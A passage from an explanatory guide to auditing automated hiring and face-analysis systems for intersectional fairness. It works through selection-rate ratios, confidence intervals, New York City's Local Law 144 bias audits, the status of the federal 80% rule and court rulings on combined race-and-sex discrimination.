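An auditor can start with the protected attributes listed in the laws that apply to the system. Another attribute is worth adding if there is reason to suspect unfairness and the cells stay large enough to measure. In the hiring example, adding nationality would split 50 Black women into groups too small for the auditor to learn much from. People in cells below the minimum size should still count towards the coarser groups, because leaving them out can invalidate the guarantee.

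Some applicants won't have stated their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show how to calculate the effect. If a system selected a of a group's n known members, and x applicants have unknown attributes, the group's true selection rate lies between

a / (n + x) and (a + x) / (n + x).

With 20 unknown applicants, the rate for Black women could be anywhere from 10/70 (14%), if all 20 are Black women the employer rejected, to 30/70 (43%), if all 20 are Black women it selected.

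### Choose a definition and a tolerance

Differential fairness suits an audit that aims to protect small groups, or to cover coarser groups without listing them. A minimum ratio of 0.8 between selection rates is easy to explain and matches the US hiring guidelines. If rejection does serious harm, such as keeping someone in jail, the auditor should also limit the ratio between rejection rates.

Subgroup fairness suits an audit when the main concern is how many people a system affects, or when numeric attributes don't form useful cells. The auditor can set γ by deciding how large an excess or shortfall of selections to allow a group.

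Under subgroup fairness, the auditor must also either list the coarser groups or require that half the sum of the cells' size-weighted gaps be at most γ. Listing the groups is usually better when there are few, because chance differences inflate the sum.

An auditor can report both ε and γ, but should say in advance which one decides whether the system passes.

### Compute the cells with intervals

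The auditor then counts the members and selections in each cell. If the applicants are a sample from a larger pool, each rate needs an interval:

| Cell | Selected | Selection rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 261 of 450 | 58% | 53% to 62% |
| White women | 184 of 400 | 46% | 41% to 51% |
| Black men | 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Black women | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

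The ratio between two rates needs its own interval. Suppose the employer selected a of n people in one group and b of m in another. A standard approximation is to divide and multiply the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m)).

For women and men, the square root is about 0.065, so the factor is 1.14. The ratio of 0.74 then has an interval from 0.65 to 0.84.

The worst ratio needs more caution because the auditor picks it out of six pairs of cells. Black women's rate is 0.33 times Black men's, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.59. If we widen the interval to allow for all six pairs, its upper end rises to 0.72, which is still below 0.8.

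Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for the data to reject the assumption of fairness. An audit therefore needs a verdict of "insufficient data" in addition to pass and fail.

### Decide what the cells settle

If the data show that every pair of cells has a ratio of at least 0.8, the coarser groups need no further test. If a cell fails or is uncertain, the coarser groups could still pass or fail, so they need their own tests. In the example, the worst ratio between cells is 0.33, but the ratio for race is 0.89.

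Selection rates for the coarser groups are still worth computing, because larger groups give more precise estimates. Suppose every group has an observed selection rate of 50%. To show with 95% confidence that the two sexes meet the 80% rule, an auditor needs about 155 people of each sex, or 310 in total. To show the same for all six pairs of four equally large cells, the auditor needs about 280 people per cell, or 1,120 in total. With 500 applicants, the auditor could therefore confirm a pass for sex but not for the cells.

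### A model finding

A report on the hiring example could read:

> The model selected 515 of 1,000 applicants for interview. Selection rates by race meet the 80% rule in this sample. The model selected 46.7% of Black applicants and 52.4% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.89 (95% interval 0.74 to 1.07). The sample is too small to confirm that the ratio is above 0.8 in the wider pool of applicants. Selection rates by sex do not meet the rule, as the model selected 43.1% of women and 58.4% of men, a ratio of 0.74 (0.65 to 0.84). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although the true ratio could be slightly above 0.8. The largest gap is between Black women and Black men. The model selected 10 of 50 Black women and 60 of 100 Black men, a ratio of 0.33 (0.19 to 0.59). This ratio is clearly below 0.8 after allowing for all six comparisons among the four race-and-sex groups. The audit covers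 only sex and race, and it does not show why the rates differ.

The finding gives the race and sex results first because laws usually name those groups. But the race result would be misleading without the race-by-sex cells, since Black men's high selection rate offsets Black women's low one. The report should also include the table of cells so readers can check the figures or apply another measure.

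### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires something similar for software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants, or employees up for promotion, if the result largely determines the decision. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

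The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed requirements. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio", separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for their intersections. The lowest ratio among the intersections is therefore another form of differential fairness, limited to the favourable outcome.

The rules set no minimum ratio, so the employer in the hiring example could publish ratios of 0.89, 0.74 and 0.33 and keep using its model.

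#### The official example

The rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants:

| Groups compared | Group with the lowest impact ratio | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | 0.979 |
| Race and ethnicity | Black applicants | 0.84 |
| Intersections | Native American or Alaska Native women | 0.789 |

Only the intersectional ratio is below 0.8. It is based on 17 women, seven of whom the tool selected. If the tool had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90.

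The example also includes 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. By the calculation that Gerchick and colleagues use, the selection rate for Native American women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Here, that covers groups of up to 51 people, so the auditor could omit the ratios of three intersections, including Native American women. Every remaining ratio would be above 0.8. The published summary must still justify each exclusion and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

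A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure, and a minimum number of people would be more consistent. The rules' second example has only 168 applicants with known attributes, and 2% of that is about three people. The auditor must therefore report ratios for cells of four people in that example, but may leave out a cell of 32 in the first.

The first example also contains a mistake. The race table gives Hispanic applicants a selection rate of 50%, but the intersectional table gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women. Both rates are below 50%, so the combined rate must be too. Adding up the cells gives 172 selections among 395 applicants, or 43.5%, which lowers the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84. Readers can check any published audit the same way.

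#### Problems with the score version

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers often use a different cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

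The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool favours men at one employer and women at another, the two gaps can cancel out. The pooled results are then a poor guide to how the tool treats applicants at either employer.

#### What employers have published

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by intersection, so an audit limited to sex would have missed them.

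Missing data make even the favourable results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Among the ratios for which the researchers could calculate limits, 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. The figure was 28% if they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. The 2% exclusion often removed ratios for Indigenous groups.

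Some audits used artificial "test data", which the rules allow when there isn't enough real data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit can't show how a tool treats real people.

#### Enforcement

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit, as DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

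Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But stricter enforcement alone wouldn't force an employer to fix a low ratio, because the law requires only an audit, a published summary and notice to applicants.

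### The 80% rule in federal law

The 80% rule has never been a complete legal test. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC itself called it "merely a rule of thumb". The rule helps identify disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact liability in civil rights enforcement. In June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The department argued that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. The opinion covers the 1978 hiring guidelines that contain the 80% rule, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department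 of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional*. The EEOC has also proposed rescinding its part of those guidelines.

The opinion doesn't change the Civil Rights Act or end disparate-impact claims by private individuals or under state law, as the National Law Review explains in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers still have a legal reason to look for disparities, but less reason to expect a federal agency to act on them. An auditor can use 0.8 as a benchmark but shouldn't describe a ratio above it as proof of legal compliance.

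Correcting a gap raises separate legal questions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so an employer can't lower the cut-off for Black women to make the selection rates equal.

Data may also become harder to compare. In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose ending the annual report in which large employers list their workers by race and sex, as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. New York City's Local Law 144 takes its categories from that report, so the city may need to define its own if the requirement ends.

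### Intersectional claims in court

US courts have become more open to intersectional claims since *DeGraffenreid* in 1976. On appeal the next year, the Eighth Circuit upheld General Motors' seniority system but said it didn't entirely accept the trial court's reasoning on race and sex. In *Jefferies v Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), the Fifth Circuit ruled that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and white women fairly.

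In *Lam v University of Hawaii* (1994), the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument much like a single-attribute check. An Asian woman had applied for a post at a law school, and the trial court counted it in the university's favour that the school had seriously considered an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit said a court must ask whether the employer discriminated based on the combination of race and sex. In *Frappied v Affinity Black Hawk Gaming* (2020), the Tenth Circuit also allowed claims that combine sex and age.

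The Court of Justice of the European Union took a narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), ruling that a combination of grounds can't establish discrimination if neither ground does so separately. A pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland didn't recognise same-sex civil partnerships until Parris was over 60. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, by Kanubala and Valera, presents the case as a clear example of discrimination that neither age nor sexual orientation would have caused alone.

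An employer that passes an audit on each attribute separately may still face an intersectional claim in the United States. Under the reasoning in *Parris*, the same evidence might not be enough to support such a claim.

### A recent audit of face analysis

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited models that classify the gender of people in photographs. They combined demographic attributes, such as race and age, with conditions such as lighting and image quality. They set a minimum group size before looking for the worst group. After trying several ways of improving the models, they audited the same kinds of groups again.

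The largest gap was for a standard image-recognition network on UTKFace, a dataset of labelled faces. The network was right for 92.34% of all images but only 65.91% of those in the worst group. A group needs at least 44 images to produce 65.91%. With exactly 44 images, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 78%, so the group's true accuracy would be uncertain but still well below the average.

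The second audit shows why one summary figure isn't enough:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.34% | 65.91% | 26.43 points |
| Focus on the worst-performing group | 89.41% | 72.73% | 16.68 points |
| More weight on rare groups | 92.70% | 74.19% | 18.51 points |

The second method gave the smallest gap, but almost a third of its improvement came from lower overall accuracy. The third method was better for both the worst group and the average. No method was best on every dataset. Aslam and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

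### What a pass does not show

A pass on ε or γ means that the measured gaps are within a limit, not that the system treats people equally at every stage. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the two effects cancel out in the final rates. Comparing how much each feature contributes to the decisions for each group can reveal this.

Kanubala and Valera argue that current measures also miss what is distinctive about intersectional discrimination, which is that it can't be explained by adding separate effects of race and sex. They measure this interaction with a simple sum. In the hiring example, it is

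Black women − white women − Black men + white men = 20 − 46 − 60 + 58 = −28 points.

If the effects of race and sex were additive, Black women's selection rate would be 48%. Their actual rate is 28 points lower. But an additive pattern can give the same ε. If the rates were 60% for white men, 40% for white women and Black men, and 20% for Black women, the interaction would be zero and ε would still be ln 3.

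In experiments with artificial loan data, Kanubala and Valera found that subgroup fairness, differential fairness and similar measures responded more strongly to additive bias than to interaction alone. This is a weakness if an auditor wants to identify the cause of a gap. If the auditor wants to measure the gap's size, a measure should respond more when two disadvantages add up. Reporting the interaction alongside ε can serve both purposes.

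#### Does parity ask too little?

Kong (2022) argues that equal rates don't do enough about structural oppression. For example, an employer could interview the same share of applicants in every cell and still underpay the Black women it hires. Its audit would also leave out people whom past discrimination had discouraged from applying.

Kong also sees a dilemma in choosing the groups. An auditor can keep dividing groups into smaller ones indefinitely, or stop and risk missing unfairness within the groups that remain. Fixing the attributes in advance prevents an auditor from stopping wherever the results look best, but it doesn't show that the stopping point is right.

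Islam and colleagues accept much of Kong's criticism. They believe their definition could be extended to correct unfairness beyond equal rates, but they leave this to future work.

#### Does parity ask too much?

Other critics argue that parity ignores legitimate differences between groups, such as differences in qualifications. An auditor with data on who was qualified can test part of this objection. In the earlier version of the hiring example that included this data, 40% of Black women and 50% of white women were qualified. The model selected 40% of the qualified Black women but 80% of the qualified white women.

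If the model had selected qualified and unqualified Black women at the same rates as their white counterparts (80% and 12%), it would have selected 39.2% of Black women instead of 20%. The difference in qualifications therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 26-point gap with white women, and the model's different treatment of similarly qualified women accounts for the other 19.

Foulds and co-authors would question even the 7 points, because they argue that unfair conditions affect people's qualifications. In their 2023 paper, they separate predicting performance, which is a statistical task, from deciding who should receive an opportunity, which is a policy question. A college might predict grades correctly and still decide not to admit students on predicted grades alone.

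This reply assumes, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, that people's underlying potential doesn't differ much between groups. An audit can measure how much of a gap remains after accounting for factors such as qualifications, but whether a factor is a fair reason for the gap is a moral and political judgement.
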